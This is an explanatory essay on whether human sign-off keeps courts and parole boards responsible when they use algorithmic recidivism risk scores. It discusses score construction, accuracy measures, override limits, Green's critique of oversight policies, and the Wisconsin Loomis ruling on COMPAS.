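# Human sign-off on algorithmic risk scores in parole and sentencing

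## How risk scores reach judges and parole boards

A risk score is a number or a band, such as low, medium or high, that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Courts, prisons and parole boards in the United States, Canada, Spain, the Netherlands and elsewhere consult these scores when they decide whom to imprison, for how long, and whom to release. A risk tool is the questionnaire, formula and software that produce the score. Sign-off is the rule or practice that a named person or a board makes or approves each decision after seeing the score. It is the usual safeguard against letting a formula decide people's liberty. Whether sign-off keeps the institution responsible depends on how the score reaches the decision-maker, what the score means, and how free the decision-maker is to depart from it.

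### What judges and parole boards decide

After a conviction, the judge chooses between prison and a sentence in the community, sets the length, and may add restrictions such as electronic tagging, all within limits set by legislation. Risk tools can influence all of these choices, according to Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*. *Assessing Risk* (2019), a study of judges in Virginia, describes the theory behind most use of scores at sentencing, in which the blame a person deserves for the crime sets the maximum punishment, and the judge may consider future risk only below that maximum.

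A parole board decides whether someone who has served part of a prison term may leave under supervision. Wang (2025) compared the rules of 35 US states in *Parole in Perspective*. In 24 of them, the board can grant parole only if the applicant shows something close to a reasonable probability of obeying the law. All 35 also require the board to consider the seriousness of the crime, the applicant's criminal history, or both. South Carolina's board granted parole to 4 percent of applicants in 2024, while Wyoming's most recent rate was 76 percent. Because the legal standard for parole is largely a prediction, a risk score bears more directly on a parole board's task than on a judge's.

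### From case file to decision

A probation officer or member of the prison staff usually opens the case file and answers a fixed set of questions about the person's record and circumstances. A formula converts the answers into a score, and cut-offs assign the score to a risk band. The official then writes a report for the judge or parole board.

The following invented table shows the arithmetic.

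| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier convictions | None | 0 |
| | One to three | 2 |
| | Four or more | 4 |
| Age at release | 40 or over | 0 |
| | 25 to 39 | 1 |
| | Under 25 | 3 |
| Earlier breach of parole or probation | No | 0 |
| | Yes | 3 |

Totals of 0 to 3 count as low risk, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 10 as high. A 31-year-old with two earlier convictions and one breach of parole gets 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 points, which is medium. If a clerk has entered each conviction twice, the same person gets 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 points and moves to high, and the report may show only the word "high."

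The tables used to score risk can be simple. The U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling policy guidelines* (2013) gave 3 points on the first item to a person with no earlier convictions and none to a person with four or more. A high total meant a good prognosis, and the total determined the person's column in a grid. For an offense in the fifth of eight severity categories, people in the "very good" column customarily served 24 to 36 months before release, and people in the "poor" column 60 to 72. Other tools use statistical weights instead of whole-number points. RisCanvi, the tool used in Catalonia's prisons, combines 20 fixed facts, such as age at first criminal activity, with 23 that can change, such as level of education.

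Setting the cut-offs is a policy choice. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk tools in court, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that statistics can't determine whether a 20, 35 or 45 percent chance should count as high. Lowering the cut-off puts more people who would not have reoffended into the high band, while raising it leaves out more people who will reoffend. Virginia's sentencing commission set its cut-off at the score that would divert a quarter of eligible offenders from prison if judges followed it consistently.

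Risk score labels can also mislead. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) reproduces California's parole regulation, which gives the score five possible values. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 all mean high risk, for drug, property and violent offenses respectively, so a person who scores 5 is not necessarily more likely to reoffend than one who scores 3. The tool also predicts felony *arrest* within three years of release, which is an imperfect measure of crime because some offenses never lead to an arrest and some arrests are mistaken.

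Judges often receive risk scores second-hand, after at least one official has interpreted them. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes how, in Catalonia, the risk level supports an evaluation by social workers, psychologists and lawyers in the prison, which judges consider when they rule on parole.

### What "40 percent risk" means

Suppose that 200 former prisoners scored 6 on the invented table and police rearrested 80 of them within three years. The tool then assigns a 40 percent risk to the next person who scores 6. That figure is the rearrest rate for the group of 200. The score cannot separate the 80 from the other 120, because they all had the same total. A board that released everyone with a 6 could expect about 40 rearrests per hundred people, and a board that refused them all would hold about 60 people per hundred whom police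 would not have rearrested. The National Institute of Corrections, a US federal agency, likewise says that instruments support conclusions about groups, while parole boards have to decide about individuals.

Even a "high" risk band can consist mostly of people who will not do what the tool predicts, especially when the outcome is rare. If 40 out of 1,000 people will commit a violent offense, a tool that flags 60 percent of those 40 and 20 percent of the rest will flag 24 + 192 = 216 people, of whom about 11 percent will commit a violent offense. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) analyzes this problem for release before trial, where typically 2 to 5 percent of people are rearrested for violence.

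Researchers judge risk tools on two separate qualities. One is discrimination, which in statistics means the ability to rank people who reoffend above people who do not. The standard measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random scores give an expected AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. If two reoffenders scored 7 and 4, and three non-reoffenders scored 6, 5 and 3, the reoffender would have the higher score in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC would be 4/6, or about 0.67.

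Fazel and colleagues reviewed 36 validation studies, which test whether a risk tool's predictions hold for a population on which it is used. In independent studies with more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. When they pooled results by tool, one reached 0.73 and none of the others exceeded 0.66. An AUC of 0.66 means that when one person who reoffends is compared with one who does not, the tool ranks them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

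Calibration is how closely a tool's percentages match actual reoffending rates. If a tool gives 200 people a 40 percent risk, about 80 should reoffend. If only 42 do, the tool has predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. One study of Static-99, a tool for men with convictions for sexual offenses, found that same ratio among more than 17,000 men. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration. For most tools, then, there is some evidence that people with higher scores are more likely to reoffend, but very little that the stated percentages are right.

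An agency can repair calibration by changing the percentage it reports for a score. In the example, it would print 21 percent instead of 40 for everyone with that score. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* shows that this does not improve discrimination, meaning the score's ability to separate higher-risk from lower-risk people, because it leaves the order of individuals unchanged.

### From parole tables to current tools

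The use of statistical prediction in parole began in Illinois. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) recounts that in the mid-1920s the state had more than 7,000 prisoners, and parole officials spent two or three minutes with each applicant. The sociologist Ernest Burgess examined the records of 3,000 paroled men and in 1928 proposed a test with 21 factors. A man earned a point for each factor associated with better-than-average success on parole. The violation rate was 1.5 percent among men with 16 to 21 points and 76 percent among those with 2 to 4 points.

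These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Burgess tested it on the same men whose records he had used to build it. He warned that a prediction "would not be absolute in any given case." His categories included "hobo" and "ne'er-do-well." Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace such thinking to the belief that inherited defects cause most crime. They add that nearly all of Burgess's data came from around the time of sentencing, so the score could show little about whether a prisoner had changed since. They do not think these origins alone are reason to reject today's tools.

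Illinois began using the method in 1932 and 1933 and hired sociologists and actuaries to prepare a forecast for each applicant. By 1961 only one other state had followed. The federal parole board piloted its own Salient Factor Score, the points table described above, in 1972. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* reports that researchers checked the score on two further samples of released prisoners before the board adopted it. Harcourt shows that by then the tables had shrunk to a few factors, mostly about past offending.

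Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most current tools use older statistical methods, and that COMPAS, the commercial tool in Wisconsin's Loomis case, does too, as far as outsiders can reconstruct it. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Stevenson and Cox count at least 27 US states that use risk assessment tools in sentencing, and Wang found that most of the 35 parole boards consult one at some point. The Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *National Scan of Policy and Practice in Risk Assessment* (2017), a survey with responses from 43 states, found that 58 percent of purchased tools had not been validated on the local population. For tools used in release decisions, the share was half, though only ten states answered that question.

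### Advisory, default and binding scores

The law can make a risk score advisory, a default or binding. A decision-maker may follow, discount or ignore an advisory score, and US states generally use this kind in sentencing. A default score stands unless the decision-maker has a reason to depart from it. In Hawaii, for example, the parole board must release an applicant assessed as low-risk unless certain exceptions apply or the board shows good cause to refuse. A binding score determines the outcome or bars a hearing. Louisiana gives this force to scores from TIGER, which can prevent the parole board from making the decision.

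The legal force of a score or guideline is a poor guide to how much it affects decisions. In every month of the data that Wang examined, parole boards in Alabama and West Virginia granted parole far less often than their guidelines recommended. Conversely, an advisory score can have much the same effect as a binding one if nobody ever departs from it.

### Overrides and what they reveal

An override is a decision or assessment that departs from what the score indicates, and the override rate is the share of all cases in which this happens. An override can happen early, when a caseworker changes the risk band, or late, when a judge or board decides against the score. For example, the U.S. Parole Commission proposed in the Federal Register (1995) to add a point, indicating a better prognosis, to the scores of people who were 41 or older at the time of their offense. It kept the power to override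 the result for a career criminal whose risk had not fallen with age.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi model a tool's prediction as *f(X)*, where *X* stands for recorded facts, and a judge's prediction as *g(X, U, ε)*. *U* stands for relevant things the tool has no record of, such as remorse, and *ε* for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's demeanor. In this model, overrides can improve on the tool's prediction when they draw on *U*, but make it worse when they come from *ε*.

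Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both undermine human review of risk scores. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when a caseworker sees "high" on the screen and never notices the duplicated convictions in the file. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount a machine's output even when following it would improve results. *Assessing Risk* quotes a Virginia judge who reported paying little attention to the risk worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics."

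Whether a judge is right to follow or override a risk score depends on how good the judge's unaided judgment is. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Recommendation 10* assumes that tools assess reoffending risk more accurately than parole board members do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that comparisons between tools and humans have mixed results and are hard to carry out. The override rate alone cannot settle the question, because a low rate may mean that the scores are good or that nobody is checking them, and a high rate may reflect knowledge of the case or prejudice against the tool.

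### Three meanings of responsibility

When officials say that a human remains responsible, they may mean that a judge or board has the legal authority to decide. A signature is good evidence of that. They may also mean that the human's judgment influenced the outcome, which depends on whether the decision would have been different with another score or another judge. Or they may mean that someone has a duty to answer for errors. Institutional responsibility is the duty of a court, board or agency to explain its decisions, correct its mistakes and bear the consequences.

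In the Netherlands, probation officers use a risk assessment tool called OxRec to help them advise prosecutors and judges, but the judge decides the sentence. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"), reported that the software had been calculating OxRec scores wrongly since 2018. The inspectors did not examine how far the wrong scores had influenced the advice or the sentences. They did find that the probation service lacked clear direction over how its tools were validated and maintained.

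## The case for human sign-off and the case against it

Defenders of sign-off argue that a court or parole board owes certain things to the person whose liberty it takes: someone who answers for the decision, a hearing for facts the tool has no record of, attention to aims other than risk, and reasons that can support an appeal. This argument doesn't require judges to predict crime better than formulas do. Critics mostly accept these obligations but doubt that requiring a human signature fulfills them, and some think it makes matters worse by lending respectability to bad tools.

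### What sign-off is supposed to secure

Judges and board members, unlike formulas, face at least some risk of being cross-examined, reprimanded or voted out of office, which gives them a reason to take care. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a common fear that officials will hand hard decisions to algorithms to avoid responsibility for bad outcomes. Requiring a human to decide prevents this, at least formally.

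A human can also consider facts the tool does not record. Suppose the 31-year-old who scored 6 on the invented table breached parole by missing one appointment because he was in the hospital. The table gives him 3 points for the breach, the same as if he had absconded for a year. A board that hears the explanation can disregard those points, which lowers his score to 3 and puts him in the low band. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgment can serve individual justice, the principle that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalization from earlier cases.

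That argument works only if judges use the extra facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes a similar case for individual judgment where a tool lacks morally relevant information. It also describes a study in which Dhami and Ayton accurately modelled British bail decisions with simple decision trees and a few cues. A judge who works that way gains little from a hearing. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, possibly because they were better at picking relevant signals out of additional information.

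Judges and parole boards do more than predict crime. A judge has to decide how much punishment an offense deserves, and a parole board usually has to consider how serious the offense was. A risk score measures neither. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, criticizes oversight rules but still defends discretion, because officials have to reconcile ambiguous and conflicting goals in situations that no rule foresees.

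Crootof and colleagues point out that reasons matter because a prisoner who knows why the board refused parole can decide whether to accept the refusal or how to contest it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the person judged also needs room to understand, question and reshape the decision, even when the official judges well. Crootof and colleagues think such considerations might justify a central role for human judges even if a tool predicted reoffending more accurately, which they call "an immense if." But they warn that a human presence could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the human's reasons are accurate, since Martin and Waldman found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved.

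Some evidence suggests that human checks reduce errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite an audit that found 93 percent of these accusations wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 percent were still wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not be the only reason for the lower error rate.

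### Green's argument

Ben Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of guidance, and 10 documents about American risk tools in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. All 10 documents about the American tools stress discretion. The developer of COMPAS, for instance, wrote that "staff should be encouraged to use their professional judgment" and override the score where appropriate.

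Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Even nominal human involvement satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions, and courts and parole boards have human decision-makers anyway. Exercising discretion is harder, because the official has to recognize a bad score and depart from it. Green cites studies, including his own experiments with Yiling Chen, in which people rejected accurate advice and accepted inaccurate advice. London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were.

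Under the policies, "meaningful" input requires a reviewer who can disagree with the tool, understands it, and weighs all the relevant information. Green replies that officials in most high-stakes settings can already disagree, but tend to do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can make people trust a tool more even when it is wrong, and greater transparency can make them worse at detecting its errors. People also tend to defer to automated advice rather than weigh all the information, and training reduces that tendency but does not eliminate it.

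Another objection to sign-off is that an agency adopts a tool because it expects the tool to predict better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to check the predictions. This objection is persuasive for forecasts but less so for factual errors, so sign-off is a better safeguard against bad data than against a bad formula. A caseworker needs no skill at forecasting to find a duplicated conviction by comparing the form with the file, but cannot tell from a single case that the software gives the wrong weight to age.

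Green argues that requiring human oversight, even if it fails, reassures legislators and the public about tools they might otherwise reject, and shifts blame from the agency leaders and vendors responsible for a system to the employees who operate it. Officials can praise a tool as better than human judgment, then defend it by saying that a human has the last word. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a "second opinion" when the public raised concerns. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a facial recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed its human operators. The chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

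People may still be able to oversee algorithms effectively in some settings, despite the evidence against it. Much of that evidence comes from laboratory tasks or from policing and pretrial release, and Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many erroneous scores. The evidence also mainly concerns whether people catch errors. A board that never spots a bad score can still hear the prisoner and give reasons, although experiments suggest that scores lead people to give risk more weight relative to other aims. Still, the evidence is strong enough that agencies should check whether their oversight works rather than assume it does.

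### Oversight before adoption

Green would keep human judgment but move the main safeguard to the point where an agency decides whether to use a tool. In the first of his proposal's two stages, the agency would justify in writing why the tool should be used in the decision at all. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the tool is. For the rest, whether the tool is justified would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool has proved in rigorous, open testing. The standard would be higher where more is at stake.

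If a decision needs a lot of discretion, humans should make it alone by default. The agency may add a tool only if the tool is trustworthy and research shows that it improves human decisions. Developers would study whether it does in the laboratory, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring after adoption.

In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the agency's report and can reject it. One of Green's models is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

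Sentencing and parole need a lot of discretion. Under this scheme, a state would have to show that judges or board members decide better with the score than without it. Validating the tool would not be enough. Agencies in the 2017 national survey had not even locally validated most of the tools they had bought.

One objection is that the burden of proof applies only to the tool. An agency that cannot meet that burden keeps relying on unaided human judgment, which nobody has to validate. Green answers in part that other mechanisms already constrain officials' discretion, and that rejecting a tool does not rule out other reforms.

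### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator acts as a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technological system. The blame is misplaced because it falls on the operator, who had only limited control over what the system did.

Elish's examples come from industry and transport. During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the core, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored persistent trouble with the plant's filters. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot returned control to the pilots, who mishandled the plane, and all 228 people on board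 died. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez received three years of probation and that prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which had deactivated the car's automatic emergency braking. Authorities say Vasquez was streaming a television show on a phone and looking down. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she looked at a messaging program on her work phone. Federal investigators named her failure to watch the road as the main cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of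 its drivers as contributing factors.

Operators do not always get the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when fault had already been assigned. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form immediately after a highly publicized event. She is writing about public perception of blame, which can influence legal liability but is separate from it.

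In parole, this pattern would probably have a lopsided effect. When someone the board released commits a serious crime, the crime is public and the board members' names are on the decision, but when the board keeps someone in prison because of a wrong score, there is usually nothing to report. Members who expect blame only for releases have a reason to follow high scores and distrust low ones, however good or bad the tool is. Board members have real authority, so they fit Elish's concept only loosely. It better fits the caseworker who fills in the questionnaire but had no say in the choice of tool, its formula or its cut-offs.

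### What is the human there to do?

Legal scholars who support a human role in these systems concede much of this. Crootof and colleagues write that regulators often "deploy humans sloppily" and rarely explain what they want the human to accomplish. They list nine possible roles: correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, giving reasons, protecting dignity, carrying responsibility, showing that the authorities have done something, slowing the process, preserving jobs, and connecting the system with its users.

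These roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions must understand how the tool works but doesn't necessarily need the power to overrule it. A person who is there only to absorb blame needs no power at all. Crootof and colleagues accept that responsibility may fairly fall on a human who has "the power, information, judgment, and time to make the final decision." A parole board member who sees the word "high" and has three minutes for the file has the power but lacks the information and the time.

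Others want the law to address more than the person who signs. Lazcoz and de Hert, in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, defend human intervention but argue that it cannot work without wider governance, including impact assessments before and throughout a system's use. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail, finds that the causes are often outside the human's control, and warns against "scapegoating." *Humans Outside the Loop* points to contract terms that distance the makers of AI products from the harm they cause, and proposes shifting liability toward the makers.

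Green and the defenders of human sign-off agree that it needs institutional support. Green would not allow the tool to be used when nobody knows whether the oversight works, while Crootof and colleagues take no general position on which decisions to delegate.

### The most that overrides can correct

The number of times staff depart from a score limits how many errors sign-off can correct. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people and 200 of the scores are wrong, meaning that correct data and a correct formula would have put the person in a different risk band. (A "high" score is not wrong merely because the person never reoffends.) If staff depart from the score in 30 cases, they correct at most 30 of the 200 wrong scores, or 15 percent, and at least 170 remain.

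The general rule is:

*largest possible share of wrong scores corrected = override rate ÷ error rate*

Here, the ceiling is 3 percent divided by 20 percent, or 15 percent. If the override rate is higher than the error rate, the ceiling is 100 percent.

Actual performance is likely to be lower, because staff also override some correct scores. If half of the 30 overrides fix wrong scores and half spoil correct ones, 200 scores are still wrong. If staff picked the 30 cases at random, they would on average fix 6 scores and spoil 24, leaving 218 wrong. People may even do worse than chance. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that human monitors are less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

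However, a wrong score does not always change the decision. If the board would have refused parole in 120 of the 200 cases anyway because of the seriousness of the crime, only 80 of the errors could affect the outcome. Thirty overrides in those 80 cases could then prevent up to 37.5 percent of the bad decisions. Override counts also exclude mistakes that staff fix before the tool produces its final score.

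Raising the override rate is not an easy solution. Even if every override were correct, staff would have to override 150 of every 1,000 cases to fix three quarters of the 200 wrong scores. Green argues that when a tool needs a significant number of overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

### Signs of real review

The override rate alone cannot show whether anyone is checking the scores, so an outside inspector needs other evidence. If decision-makers write down their own assessment before seeing the score, the inspector can compare it with the final decision to see how often the score changed the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording this first assessment, along with written reasons for agreeing with the tool as well as for departing from it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval only for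 overrides, which makes agreeing easier. The inspector can also check whether the written reasons mention facts particular to the person, which is a good sign, or repeat the same paragraph in file after file.

Working conditions also matter. An inspector can count the cases each reviewer handles in a day and check whether reviewers see the answers behind the score or only the risk band. Fox Rothschild's *effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of advice from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists the authority to act independently "without fear of repercussions." Board members who can lose their posts after an unpopular release lack that freedom, whatever the statute provides. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high.

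The results of human review are the hardest evidence to fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests auditing a sample of cases in which staff agreed with the score and counting the errors they missed. An agency can also check whether overrides mostly raise or lower the assessed risk, and whether they affect racial groups differently. It can put known errors into training files and see how often reviewers catch them. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous testing of this kind because ineffective oversight could leave people worse off.

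Inspectors should also check what the agency does when a reviewer finds an error. At a minimum, the agency should correct that person's file. If the cause could have affected other people, the agency should also find them, recalculate their scores and reopen the decisions that relied on the original scores.

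## Wisconsin: the Loomis ruling on a secret score

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a judge may consider a risk score at sentencing even when the company that sells the tool keeps the formula secret, provided that the score does not determine the outcome. It is much less clear how anyone could enforce that condition. A judge's written reasons are often the only evidence an outsider has of how the judge used a score, and American appeal courts depend on them when a defendant challenges its use.

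### The charges, the scores and the sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offenses, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. Loomis said he had driven the car only after the shooting. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three but had them "read in," which allows a Wisconsin judge to consider them at sentencing. The sentence still can't exceed the maximum for the admitted offenses, which for Loomis was seventeen and a half years.

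Judge Scott Horne ordered a presentence report, which came with an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a person's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. It separately assesses needs such as housing and treatment for substance abuse. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The report warned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to send someone to prison.

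The prosecutor still argued that the scores were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence." Judge Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community." Horne then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime and saying that Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk tools all suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend." Horne also believed the prosecution's account of the shooting and treated it as a serious aggravating factor. He imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

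### Three due process claims

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that using the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

Loomis first argued that the secrecy of COMPAS violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. Defendants also have a right to check the presentence report for mistakes, but Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not find out how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him. The court answered that he could still see the scores and much of the information behind them. His report, which the judge had also seen, listed 21 questions with their answers, including 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody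 while on parole. Loomis could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that other facts made the scores misleading.

This answer deals with errors in the data but not in the formula. If COMPAS worked like the invented points table, Loomis could have checked whether a clerk had counted his convictions correctly, but not whether four convictions deserved 4 points or 1. The judge could not have checked that either, which put the two on an equal footing but did not make the score more accurate.

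The court looked to studies from other states for evidence of COMPAS's accuracy, and their results were mixed. The New York study found COMPAS satisfactory. A 2007 review in California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 California study found the general scale adequate but not the violence scale. Wisconsin had chosen COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012 and had not yet completed its own validation study. The court said it was in no position to evaluate the science.

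Loomis's second claim was that the score relied on group data and so denied him an individualized sentence. Thompson compared COMPAS to the way insurers assess groups of drivers. The corrections department acknowledged in its guidance that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if they have never committed a violent offense. The court agreed that a sentence determined by such a score would raise a due process problem. But it thought that a score considered alongside other evidence gives the judge more information and so helps individualize the sentence.

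The court expected judges to disregard scores that do not fit the person, just as the department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases. The court gave no figure for how often judges do so.

The third claim was about gender. Both sides appeared to agree that men reoffend more often than women on average, but they disagreed about how COMPAS used that fact. Loomis believed that being male counted toward his score. The state believed that the tool scored everyone alike and then compared each person with others of the same gender. Because the formula was secret, neither side could prove its account. The court held that using gender makes the scores more accurate for both men and women, and that Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on gender in choosing the sentence. Loomis had not separately claimed that this use of gender violated equal protection, the constitutional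 guarantee against unequal treatment, so the court did not decide that question.

### "Considered" but not "determinative"

The court ruled that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not treat it as determinative. A judge may use a score to help divert low-risk people from prison, set the terms of supervision, and assess whether someone can be supervised safely and effectively in the community, though the score may not be the determinative factor in that assessment. The judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

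Every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must state these limits. It must also caution the judge that:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
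- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Agencies must keep monitoring and adjusting such tools as populations change.
- The developer intended COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

The court wanted these cautions updated as new research appeared. It did not require a Wisconsin validation study before COMPAS could be used, so the main consequence of not having one was that reports had to state that none had been done.

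The caution about minority offenders reflects a dispute that began less than two months before the ruling. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with new charges over the next two years in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organization ProPublica. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants. Among those who did, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower-risk. According to Humerick (2020) in *Reprogramming Fairness*, the company behind COMPAS replied that its tool predicted accurately regardless of race. Both sides could be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that in two groups of 100 people, police rearrest 60 percent of those rated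 high and 20 percent of those rated low. If the tool rates 50 people high in the first group, it wrongly flags 20 of the 60 who are not rearrested, or 33 percent. If it rates 25 people high in the second group, it wrongly flags 10 of 70, or 14 percent. Murphy (2017), in *State Justice System Uses Racially Biased Test*, quotes a follow-up report on four groups of scholars who separately concluded that when one race has a higher rearrest rate, a formula that is equally predictive for all races cannot avoid such disparities.

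The uses the court permitted overlap with those it forbade. The choice between probation and prison often depends in large part on whether someone can live safely in the community, so a score that informs that judgment will also influence the choice. Horne had cited the score while ruling out probation, and the Supreme Court still found no violation because the score had not been determinative. The rule therefore depends heavily on how a court interprets "determinative."

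### How could an appeal court tell?

At sentencing, Judge Horne named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation. After Loomis challenged the sentence, Horne said it "would have been exactly the same" if the presentence report had never mentioned COMPAS, and that the scores had only reinforced other findings. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the later account and concluded that Horne had given the assessment "little or no weight."

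Horne's later account is plausible because he believed that Loomis had been involved in a shooting, and Loomis had a long record of failing on supervision. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS.

A judge's own account is generally weak evidence of whether a risk score changed the sentence. Suppose one judge plans to impose four years, sees a "high" risk score and raises the sentence to six. Another plans six years from the start and finds that the score agrees. The score changed only the first judge's sentence, but both can truthfully write that they considered the offense, the defendant's record and the risk assessment, so an appeal court would read the same reasons in both cases. Recording the intended sentence before seeing the score would help distinguish the two cases, but the Loomis court did not require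 judges to do this.

Requiring other factors that "independently" support the sentence does not solve this problem. COMPAS scores rest largely on criminal history, so a person with a high score will usually have a record that the judge can cite separately. One study cited in the case found that gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted about as well as COMPAS. A judge can cite much of the same information twice, once as the score and once as an independent reason.

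A judge who openly let the score decide the sentence would still break the rule. Wisconsin's lawyer told the justices that the state did not want judges to impose the maximum sentence because someone was "a 10 on COMPAS." In less obvious cases, the defendant is at a disadvantage because appeal courts presume that a sentence is reasonable, and the defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor.

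All the justices who took part agreed on the result, but two wrote separately about the problem. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that the majority had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a court considers a score by observing it and weighing it with other factors, but relying on a score means depending on it, which would violate due process. The majority opinion, however, quotes *State v. Samsa*, an earlier Wisconsin ruling that a court "is free to rely on portions of the assessment." Her distinction makes the rule clearer but gives an appeal court no new evidence about what influenced the judge.

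Justice Shirley Abrahamson proposed a stricter rule that would have made judges evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant on the record. An appeal court could then see whether the judge knew that COMPAS had no Wisconsin validation study, and why the judge thought the score was useful anyway. This would make unthinking acceptance easier to spot, though it would not prove how much the score had affected the sentence.

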